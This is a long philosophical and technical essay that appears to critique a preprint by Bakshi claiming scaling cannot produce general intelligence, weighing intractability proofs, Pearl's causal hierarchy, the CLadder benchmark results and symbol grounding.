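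The premise behind the rest of the argument also conflicts with a strict reading of the embodiment constraint. Bakshi states this constraint as the view that cognition is "not separable from the physical, biological substrate in which it is implemented". Read strictly, this means that nothing without a biological body could think, so cognition could not be realized in silicon. Bakshi defends a more moderate view, but only the strict reading would make embodiment a barrier for every machine.

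Bakshi can fairly reply that something realizable in many ways need not be realizable in every way. A corkscrew can be made of steel or aluminium, but not of butter. Similarly, a language model of any size may be the wrong sort of thing to realize general intelligence. But multiple realizability cannot show that it is. An argument for that conclusion would have to rest on facts about language models, such as what they can learn about causes from text.

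Kim's criticism of Fodor raises a smaller problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* puts it, physicalists who accept multiple realizability must either deny that mental types make a causal difference or identify them with physical types. Bakshi would not want to say either of these things about the constraints.

### Independence as a rule and as a result

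Bakshi admits a constraint to the list only if it is "not derivable from or subsumable under any other entry". In the later section on non-reducibility, Bakshi argues that constraints at the same level do not reduce to one another, and says that this "follows from the demarcation criteria", which include the same test. The listed constraints are therefore irreducible to one another because of how they were selected, so their irreducibility is not a discovery about intelligence.

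Bakshi can answer the charge of circularity, because a rule for admitting candidates does not determine which ones will pass. Seven of the original thirty failed, and the preprint also discusses several proposed mergers on their merits. Chemistry offers a respectable precedent. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier listed as elements the substances that chemists had not managed to break down. His elements had resisted decomposition by definition, but whether oxygen belonged on the list was an empirical question. He also listed lime, from which Humphry Davy later extracted a metal.

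So the method is a reasonable way to draw up a list, which Bakshi calls provisional, but it does not justify using the independence of the listed requirements as a premise. Lavoisier could not have used his rule to prove that nobody would ever decompose lime, and Bakshi's rule has the same limitation. Bakshi's rule is also for determining whether one requirement is, by definition, part of another or derivable from it. The conclusion depends instead on how systems learn, and specifically on whether a system that gets better at one requirement will also get better at the other.

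### Reading without writing

After some strokes, a person can write a sentence but cannot read it back. Reading and writing are therefore distinct abilities, and these patients are better evidence for that than we have for most of the bridges. Yet children often learn both in the same lessons.

The bridge arguments overlook this possibility. In the first of them, Bakshi infers from the possibility of grounding without causal reasoning that progress in grounding "cannot carry up" to causal reasoning. If A is grounding and B is causal reasoning, the inference has this form:

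$$\text{It is possible to have } A \text{ without } B. \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Training that produces } A \text{ cannot also produce } B.$$

Non-reducibility does not imply that scaling must fall short. Suppose that 99 of every 100 systems that learned to ground their symbols also learned to reason about causes. The one exception would show that grounding is possible without causal reasoning, but a system that learned grounding would still almost certainly learn causal reasoning too. To support the conclusion, Bakshi would need to show that learning one ability makes another no more likely, or at least not likely enough to matter, and a description of one possible system cannot show this.

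If two requirements were the same, progress on one would automatically be progress on the other. Once they are distinct, anyone who expects them to improve together needs a reason, such as a shared mechanism or training data that exercises both. The bridges therefore rule out simply assuming that they will improve together, but don't show that they won't.

### A rule and a prediction

Bakshi draws a methodological rule from the argument, and the rule is sound even if the argument is not. A research program that claims progress toward general intelligence should show gains on requirements it did not target, as well as on the one it did. For example, a laboratory that improves a robot's sense of touch should test whether the robot has also become better at predicting the effects of its actions before calling the improvement a step toward AGI. The rule also applies to defenders of scaling, who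 should not treat a higher mathematics score as evidence that a model can negotiate. It does not depend on a theory of levels, but anyone who applies it should first remove the constraints whose necessity is still in doubt.

The other part that survives is an empirical prediction that gains on one constraint will not transfer to others. Bakshi predicts, for instance, that progress on symbol grounding will not improve causal reasoning. Another prediction would fail if independent researchers documented a single innovation that produced significant gains on at least three constraints at two or more levels.

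These predictions are better understood as tests of the missing premise than as consequences of non-reducibility, which is how Bakshi presents them. Grounding, causal reasoning and institutional intelligence would still be three distinct requirements if one innovation improved them all together, just as reading and writing are distinct for a child who learns both in the same year. If gains failed to transfer, the reason might be narrow training data rather than a barrier between levels.

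Even a complete absence of transfer would not show that scaling must fall short. Transfer matters most to a developer who trains a model on one requirement and hopes it will meet the others. A developer could instead train a single model on material relevant to every requirement, provided that such material existed and the model could learn from it. Progress would then take more work, because each requirement would need its own data or environments, and the developer would have to know which requirements to include.

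## Is there a proof that training on data cannot produce human-level cognition?

Training data relevant to every requirement would be useless if learning from it took longer than the age of the universe. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no practicable procedure can turn samples of human behaviour into a program that behaves even roughly like a person. Other writers reach similar conclusions from biology and from the mathematics of complex systems.

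These arguments differ in how much they would rule out. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts them mainly by the obstacle they allege. The task may be uncomputable, so that no program could do it, or computable but too slow for any program to finish in time. Or a good program may exist but be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, which would rule out machine learning but not computers in general. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many well-known arguments are about learnability, even when they sound more sweeping. Any argument that rules out all computers also has to explain how the brain can do the task.

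### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system by machine learning under ideal conditions. The data are free of errors, and each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist, and the engineer only has to find one.

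In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones that people might show in situation *s*. The method receives samples from a distribution D and must produce a program A that fits in the available memory. With probability at least δ(n), that program must meet this condition for a random situation *s* from D:

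$$\Pr\left[\,A(s)\text{ is in }B_s\,\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is how often a random guess would be right. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in a given situation, it is 5%. The margin ε and the probability δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. This is a very low bar. For situations of 10,000 bits and a power of 2, a program passes if it beats chance by one in 100 million.

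Even so, the problem is intractable, according to the theorem. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of *n* = 100 bits, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

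### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that anyone who could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem could also solve another problem that experts already consider intractable. In that other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies pairs consisting of an *n*-bit string *x* and a single bit *y*, and promises that one of two things is true:

- Perfect: some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* every time.
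- Chance: no program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* at 10,000 and *c* at one half, the second term is about one in 10³⁰, so nothing noticeably beats a coin toss. The task is only to say which case holds. This sounds easy, but it follows from a result by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a school timetable without clashes, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves NP-hard problems, even with the help of random choices, but nobody has proved it. The theorem depends on this assumption.

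Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. It would give a quick way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the pairs, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour.
2. Run it many times, and test every program it produces on fresh pairs.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so running the method enough times will almost certainly find one that beats chance. In the chance case no program of that size can pass the test. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which contradicts the assumption, so the learning method cannot exist.

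Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" and think that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also cite Fodor's remark that possibility in principle has no practical use.

### Does the theorem concern human behaviour?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the first step of the reduction. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, including those unrelated to people. The proof therefore rules out a method that works on all such distributions, but Dr. Ingenia needs one that works only on the human distribution. Guerzhoy notes that it was already well known that no efficient method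 can learn every efficiently computable function.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the argument would leave the mathematics unchanged. The argument would then seem to prove that nobody can train a program to label these photographs, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even seem to prove that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

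A puzzle shows why some distributions are hard to learn. Someone secretly picks some of 100 switches, and a lamp lights whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are on. According to the forum post *The subset parity learning problem*, gradient-based training, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that produces today's models, provably cannot learn this kind of function in polynomial time. If the switches are set at random, a guess at the chosen set that is wrong about just one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so training gets no sign that it is getting closer. Ordinary algebra can recover the chosen set from little more than 100 examples, so the obstacle is the training method, not the data. With human behaviour, partial knowledge usually does improve predictions. For example, someone who knows half the rules of chess can predict a player's moves better than someone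 who knows none.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij answers that the distributions in the proof are not wholly arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate them. Later work from van Rooij's group still treats the theorem as established. But the efficiency requirement excludes very little. It allows gibberish that no person would write, and the output of cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to hide any pattern in their input.

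A defender could instead look for hard cases within human behaviour. People with pen and paper can carry out many algorithms, including some that nobody could learn from their results alone. Guerzhoy's example is a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the output, but neither could another person, so failing would hardly count against a machine's general intelligence. The problem might also become much easier if the data included the person's working notes.

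More basically, the gap is hard to repair because a hardness proof of this sort has to cover many distributions at once, and human behaviour is only one. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a human-like program exists. If it fits in Dr. Ingenia's memory, one possible method is to ignore the data and write that program down. Nobody knows how to do this, but the method exists, so on the paper's own assumptions the theorem's claim that no tractable method exists is false for human behaviour alone. A proof about one distribution would have to account for methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that distribution, as convolution suits images.

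The low bar is also a problem. By the earlier calculation, Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average. A random guess among its tens of thousands of tokens would be right a few thousandths of 1% of the time. If writing counts as behaviour, language models already do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that this is success on simple situations, and that the theorem is about how the required resources grow as situations become more complex. But the theorem does not establish at what point those resources become prohibitive.

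None of this shows that human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy says plainly that nobody has proved that either.

If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would rule out scaling and every other way of deriving a program from samples, whatever the architecture. It would not rule out computation in general, since it assumes that the right program exists, or a working brain, since it concerns the difficulty of finding the program and not of running it. Van Rooij is a leading proponent of the tractable cognition thesis, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains as the view that human abilities must be ones that limited resources can produce in a realistic time.

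The origin of the brain is a harder problem for the theorem. Guerzhoy (2026) points out that a physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If no tractable process could do so, then either NP problems are easier than nearly everyone thinks, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A defender can answer that the theorem does not cover evolution, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Children are a closer case, because they learn from a limited sample of other people's behaviour to act far more like those people than chance would allow. A child starts with an evolved brain, but the theorem lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, including one that starts where a child does, and such a method exists if cognition is computation.

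### Uses that no list contains

In 2022, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman rejected the assumption that van Rooij and colleagues grant. Their argument is about affordances, the things an object allows a particular agent to do. For example, a chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler.

Kauffman has long illustrated the argument with a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, when tied to a stick, spear fish. No rule generates all its uses, and nobody can deduce the next one from those already known. On this view, an algorithm can only work through possibilities that somebody defined in advance, while organisms keep finding new ones because they have needs of their own. Jaeger and other colleagues extended the argument in 2024, arguing that an agent has to work out what matters in its situation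 before it can compute anything, and that working this out is not itself a computation.

*Emergence of Organisms* (2020) describes floor-sweeping robots that cannot detect the bumps that tend to lie near their recharging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent in its body that happens to fit the bumps, and from then on it reaches the sockets faster. If a mutation had caused the dent, selection would have spread and perhaps improved it. The example shows how a use can appear that nobody planned. It is an odd example for a critic of AI to rely on, though, because the agent that benefits is a machine. A critic can reply that the robot was lucky and did not recognize the opportunity.

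The usual answer to the screwdriver example is that learned systems do not work from a list of uses. A language model does have a fixed list, but it is a list of tokens, which the model combines into answers. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, including a description of the fishing spear. That space is finite and defined in advance, but so is the space of short English sentences, and people use those to describe new inventions.

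Some robotics researchers have taken a similar approach. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022) notes that people can imagine uses they have never tried, and proposes that a robot could compute such uses from learned associations between its actions and what it perceives. In *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* (2022), a robot explores its surroundings and builds its own representation of the actions they allow. Such methods may not generalize. *Geometric Affordance Perception* (2020) noted that many of them covered only a few objects and actions, and *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* (2024), which tested ChatGPT models, still described human-like perception of affordances as elusive for AI. These papers describe a difficulty for older systems, not an impossibility.

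The fact that no list contains every use of an object also does not show that no algorithm can find a new one. A person can open a tin with a screwdriver without consulting a complete list, because she sees that a thin, stiff piece of metal could lift the lid. A program that had learned about stiffness and levers might make the same connection, and experiments can test whether it does.

If the argument worked, it would apply to all computation, so new architectures would fail as well as larger models. It would not apply to brains, because it holds that organisms are not computers. But if a computer could simulate the physics of a brain closely enough, the simulated person would presumably see that the screwdriver can open the tin. Defenders have to say that no such simulation is possible, or that it would leave out something essential to living things, and the screwdriver example does not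 establish either claim.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith base their claim that no mathematical model can predict the brain on two properties of complex systems. Such systems are non-Markovian, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two, and non-ergodic, which means that averaging over time and space loses information. In a long marriage, for example, the effect of a remark at breakfast may depend on an argument ten years ago, and an average over thousands of other couples would be little help in predicting it.

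Landgrebe and Smith infer that any approximate model will diverge from reality exponentially fast. They also say there is no distribution from which anyone could sample adequate training material for language. Van Rooij and colleagues make a much more favorable assumption, that Dr. Ingenia has perfect samples.

Rapaport objects that this holds at most for present-day mathematics. The objection matters because AGI would be impossible only if no future mathematics could do better. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work showed that no program can do this, because assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they cite the opinions of physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.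 Rapaport also points out that a textbook they use as an authority calls complex systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

Exponential drift would matter if the goal were to predict a particular person. Weather forecasts drift this way, and after a few weeks a simulated storm has no counterpart in the real sky, but it still behaves like a storm. An artificial mind would likewise need to behave intelligently, not match anyone's next thought. Rapaport adds that leaving out details may be necessary as well as permissible, since a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would find it harder to fly.

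Later evidence counts against one of the book's more specific claims. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably produced such replies already, although he did not think it understood them. Language models also process the whole of a long conversation before they reply, not just the last step or two.

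Like the argument from affordances, this one is directed at all computation, and it exempts the brain because Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine. But people also live among complex systems they cannot predict, including one another, and manage with rough, incomplete models. If such models are enough for human intelligence, the lack of perfect ones cannot by itself prevent a machine from being intelligent.

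Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most that statistical learning with neural networks will not reach AGI on its own. He would combine it with other methods, such as explicit programs for common-sense reasoning. He compares them to someone who says that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket could get there. His reply defends the possibility of AGI, but he too doubts that scaling alone would achieve it.

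## Can a system trained on text learn cause and effect?

Causal reasoning has the firmest mathematical basis of anything on Bakshi's list. A theorem now makes Judea Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening exact. The theorem is not in serious dispute, but people disagree about whether it prevents a language model from learning about causes by reading.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

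Pearl sorted questions into three rungs of a ladder. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with medicine. On the first rung, seeing, a doctor asks what a symptom indicates about a disease. On the second, doing, a patient asks whether taking an aspirin will cure her headache. On the third, imagining, she asks whether the aspirin stopped her headache, which depends on what would have happened if she had not taken it.

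A first-rung probability, P(y | x), is the chance of y in cases where x happens to occur. A second-rung probability, P(y | do(x)), is the chance of y if someone makes x occur. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer has fallen, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Third-rung questions, or counterfactuals, are about how a case whose outcome is known would have turned out if something had been different.

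Bareinboim and colleagues represent the world as a structural causal model. The model has a rule that sets the value of each observed variable from other variables and hidden background factors, and it assigns probabilities to the hidden factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a chosen value and leaving the other rules unchanged. A complete model determines the answers to questions on all three rungs. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) compares moving down the ladder to a projection. Moving up is hard because models that differ on a higher rung can match on a lower one, just as different solid objects can cast the same shadow.

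The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the data from one rung do not determine the answers on the next, because some other model would produce the same data but different answers. "Almost every" means, roughly, that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

### Two examples with coins

Suppose that X is a fair coin and that a machine always turns a second coin, Y, to match it. In a rival model, X and Y don't affect each other, but both copy a hidden fair coin. A spectator sees the same thing in either case, two heads half the time and two tails the other half. Then someone places X heads up by hand:

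$$
P(Y=\text{heads} \mid do(X=\text{heads})) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } Y \text{ copies } X\\
\tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if both copy a hidden coin}
\end{cases}
$$

A million more observations would not tell the spectator which model is right, but a few experiments would.

In the second example, X and a hidden coin U are separate fair coins. In one model, Y copies U. In the other, Y = X xor U, so Y shows heads when exactly one of X and U does. All four combinations of X and Y are equally common in both models, so observing X and Y can't distinguish the models. Experiments can't either, because in both models Y shows heads half the time whichever way up someone places X.

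Suppose X and Y both came up heads. What would Y have shown if X had been tails? If Y copies U, then U must be heads, and Y would still have shown heads. If Y = X xor U, then U must be tails, and Y would have shown tails.

The same arithmetic applies to a drug trial in which half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A patient who took the drug and recovered owes her recovery to it only in the second case, and even a perfect trial cannot show which case applies. As Pearl noted in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can go back and see how the treated patients would have done without the treatment.

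*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) reports exceptions between the second and third rungs. One is the machine that turns Y to match X. Placing X always fixes Y, so experiments also show what Y would have shown if X had been different.

### What the theorem limits

The theorem limits what both people and machines can infer from a given kind of data. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time and more data of the same kind don't help, a point that a critic of scaling can use. A network trained only on readings from weather stations could not work out what would happen if someone pushed the barometer's needle, however large the network grew.

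But people do learn about causes, partly by experiment and partly by making assumptions. Much of the same chapter explains how a scientist who already knows some of the causal structure can calculate the effect of an action from observations alone. For example, if a spectator sees that X and Y always agree, and knows that no hidden coin affects both and that Y cannot affect X, she can conclude that Y copies X. The theorem is not about architectures, so it does not prevent a neural network from using such assumptions.

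It is also unclear whether text counts as first-rung data. A model only observes during pretraining, since it doesn't choose any of the words. But the rungs concern the variables a question is about, and in a question about coins those are the states of the coins rather than the words describing them. If a notebook contains the sentence "I turned the first coin over and the second one turned over too", the model observes a report of an experiment. A model that predicts many such notebooks well has information the spectator lacked. Similarly, medical journals report clinical trials, and repair manuals explain what happens when someone loosens a valve.

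A critic can reply that reports may be false or selective, and that the model has to work out which sentences describe interventions. Human readers have the same problems, though they can also check a claim by trying it (whether understanding requires such contact with the world is the question of symbol grounding). A better objection is that text contains only the results of experiments that someone has done and written up. In a new situation, reciting old results would not be enough, and a model has to combine what it has read.

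Reinforcement learning further weakens the analogy with a spectator. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves list it as the form of machine learning that belongs to the second rung. A model that writes a program, runs it, changes one line and runs it again is experimenting, although it learns more about programs this way than about drugs.

Experiments alone usually can't answer questions on the third rung, such as a court's question about what would have happened without the defendant's action. Judges have to rely on assumptions about how brakes, poisons and people work, and many of these assumptions are written down where a language model can learn them.

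### What a reliable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, started instead with an agent that already copes well with change and asked what must be true of it. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment she hasn't dealt with before. She cannot experiment on them at random. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

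They proved that an agent's decisions under enough different changes contain a causal model of its environment. A bet on the coins shows how someone could extract it. Suppose that placing X heads up makes Y show heads 80% of the time. An experimenter tells the agent that she will place X heads up with probability *q*, and otherwise place Y tails up. The agent then bets on Y. Heads is the better bet when 80% × *q* is more than 50%, so a perfect agent switches from tails to heads when *q* rises above 62.5%. An observer who finds that switching point can recover the 80% by dividing 50% by 62.5%, without looking inside the agent.

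Real agents make mistakes. If this one switched anywhere between 60% and 65%, the observer's estimate would be between about 77% and 83%. Richens and Everitt proved more generally that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret, as long as the regret is small. Regret is the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible expected score. The recovered model may also miss some weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

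The main assumptions are demanding:

- The agent does well after every local intervention, meaning a change to a variable that does not depend on the other variables, and after every random mixture of such changes. This includes changes to variables the agent cannot see.
- The agent's decision affects its score but not the environment. Predicting the weather qualifies, but steering a ship does not.
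- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.

Richens and Everitt expected that the second assumption could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, shows that the result holds "even under mediation", that is, when decisions affect the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because any knowledge needed in that easier situation is also needed when the agent must find out for itself. Like the hierarchy theorem, this one allows for rare exceptions.

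*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, makes a related argument about agents whose actions change their surroundings. If an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, its choices contain an approximate model of what each action leads to, and longer goals require a more accurate model. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and that the rules of the environment stay fixed. An agent that needs to plan only one step ahead may have no such model.

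These results support Bakshi's claim that a general intelligence needs causal knowledge. They give less support to treating causal reasoning as a separate project, because an agent that learned to cope with enough kinds of change would acquire causal knowledge in the process. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective leads to general competence.

They also warn that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that an agent will learn the right one, since the training data may not determine which model is right. Nobody has shown that a language model copes with every local intervention in any realistic environment, so the theorem does not establish that today's models have this kind of causal knowledge. "Learned" here means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's decisions, not that the agent reasons with it in steps.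 The recovered model can be used to answer questions on the second rung but not the third.

There is some more direct evidence that a network can learn more than surface patterns from sequences. Richens and Everitt describe a small GPT model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. Othello has simple, fixed rules, so the result shows that this kind of learning is possible but doesn't establish what a model learns about medicine.

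### CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known test of causal reasoning in language models. A program picks a causal structure, a story, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types spread over Pearl's three rungs, then writes a yes-or-no question and calculates the answer. For example, a question might explain which factors affect which, give the recovery rates of people who do and don't take a drug, and ask whether taking it makes recovery more likely. Because the program can generate new questions, a model cannot simply have memorized them.

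The first evaluations found scores only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and Jin and colleagues concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes. Scores have since risen a great deal. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested a range of models on them. GPT-3.5 scored 56%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning switched on. The table gives averages by rung, calculated from their results for each question type. The random forest in the last row is a simple statistical classifier that used only superficial features of each question, such as its length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities.

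| | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | 81% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 74% | 92% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Random forest | 93% | 95% | 72% | 87% |

These results call for caution because the random forest, which has no causal knowledge, does better than GPT-5.5 without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues found that the generator's questions contain shortcuts. Many second-rung questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In one first-rung type, about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question includes the word "not".

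CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned these shortcuts in training. To test how easily this could happen, Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on the public questions. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

They also removed information that a correct solution needs. Deleting the background conditions and the description of the causal structure lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the given probabilities made the questions unanswerable, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could matter more than large ones. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it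 was wrong nearly every time.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that a high CLadder score is not good evidence of formal causal reasoning, and their experiments support that. Their view that the models most likely learned the generator's shortcuts is less convincing. A model that had mainly learned the shortcuts should do well where they work and badly where they don't. The collider questions have the simplest shortcut, and the random forest got every one of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning managed only 70%. On deterministic counterfactuals, a type of third-rung question, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 93% or more.

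The results of the deletion tests have other explanations too. A model that isn't told the causal structure can assume the simplest one, and a model that isn't given the numbers can guess from everyday knowledge, such as that smoking is bad for the lungs. A model that can guess without this information may still use it when it is provided. The "hard-working" result probably comes from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, because a near-identical question in the same experiment had a success rate of 8%, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning gets 99% of such questions right.

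### Does counterfactual performance stay weak?

According to Bakshi, CLadder results show that leading models do nearly perfectly on the first rung and much worse on the other two. Bakshi acknowledges that by early 2026 reasoning models had narrowed the gap on the second rung, but not on the third. Bakshi also reports that scores fall sharply when researchers rename the variables or use unfamiliar causal structures.

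This is out of date for CLadder itself. GPT-5.5 with reasoning averages 92% on the third rung, only slightly below its scores on the other two. GPT-4 did fit the description of a weak model, but even it was not at its best on the first rung. Renaming the variables doesn't hurt GPT-5.5's performance either. It scored 94% on the original questions that use nonsense words for the variables and 95% on those whose causal links contradict common sense, compared with 95% on the newly generated questions. But the original questions are public, so they are a weaker test than new ones would be.

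Other tests are less favourable. *CounterBench* (2025) contains five types of third-rung question. Clarke and colleagues chose it because a different team had built it, with abstract variable names and a design similar to CLadder's. Every commercial model they tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about the level of guessing. If the models could reason about counterfactuals in general, their scores should not have fallen this far on such a similar test.

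This is the best evidence for Bakshi's view, but it is odd that all the models scored almost exactly 50%, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get very different scores on nearly every other test. The cause may lie partly in the test or in the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. *CounterBench* reports large gains from a method that guides models through the steps of formal causal inference and lets them backtrack. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on *CounterBench*, so this test has shortcuts too, and a high score on it would not have proved much.

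Clarke and colleagues also summarize several other tests from 2025 and 2026. In one, changing the labels of variables changed models' conclusions, as Bakshi says. In another, accuracy fell as problems combined more causal steps, for every model except OpenAI's o1. In a third, which used randomly sampled puzzles to prevent memorization, o4-mini produced answers in CLadder's style without being asked to, which suggests that it had seen CLadder in training. Some of these tests used models that are now old.

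Formal puzzles also leave out much of what people mean by counterfactual reasoning. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so they scored the explanations. A separate model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal claims and checked whether the answer supported each one. It also graded each answer against a list of criteria for a good explanation, including whether it stuck to the imagined premise.

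GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GPT-5.5's causal links were sounder on scientific and technical questions (72.8) than on historical and social ones (57.4). Wang and colleagues found that fluent answers often skipped steps or drifted back toward the real world. These lapses suggest a weakness, but a score of 64.6 does not mean that about a third of the answers were wrong. It is hard to say how weak the score is without knowing what the same judge, GPT-5.4, would give a good historian. GPT-5.4 may also give higher scores to answers in the style of its successor.

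Counterfactual performance is no longer weak on the benchmark Bakshi relies on. There is some evidence that it is brittle, mainly from *CounterBench* and the tests with changed labels, but nobody has cleanly separated failures of reasoning from faults in the tests. Researchers disagree about whether current systems reason causally in Pearl's sense, and some cite high CLadder scores as evidence that they do, so Bakshi goes too far in saying it is "not disputed" that they don't.

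A better test would keep its question generator secret, as Clarke and colleagues recommend, and compare every model with a simple classifier trained on the same kind of question. Better testing also matters for Bakshi's predictions, since the preprint suggests CLadder as one way to measure whether progress in symbol grounding carries over to causal reasoning. A test could also let the model experiment on an unfamiliar simulated system before answering. The hierarchy theorem gives a reason to prefer that design, because the model could then collect second-rung data about a system that no text describes.

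## Does understanding require contact with the physical world?

A model can read that loosening a valve lowers the pressure. The symbol grounding problem is whether its word "valve" refers to valves or is connected only to other words. The separate question of embodiment is whether an agent needs a body to form its concepts.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad used the example of a Chinese dictionary to argue that definitions alone cannot supply every meaning. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), some words must get their meanings from elsewhere, probably from the senses.

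Harnad and his co-workers also estimated how many words must be learned from experience. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word used in a definition to the word it defines. If "big" means "large" and "large" means "big", the arrows form a loop, and a learner who knows neither word can't learn either from its definition. Learning one of them from experience breaks the loop. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, reports that learning about 1,000 well-chosen words this way would break every loop, and the learner could then learn the rest from definitions.

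Much of that paper is a conversation with GPT-4, in which Harnad applies the argument to the model itself. A person who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, because she knows what "horse" and "stripes" refer to. In Harnad's view, GPT-4 has no such experience to start from, so descriptions cannot ground its words. Its explanations can still teach a human reader, as a dictionary can, because the reader has had contact with the world. Harnad admits that he finds the model's performance surprising, and he suspects that regularities in language itself, which appear only in enormous bodies of text, help explain it.

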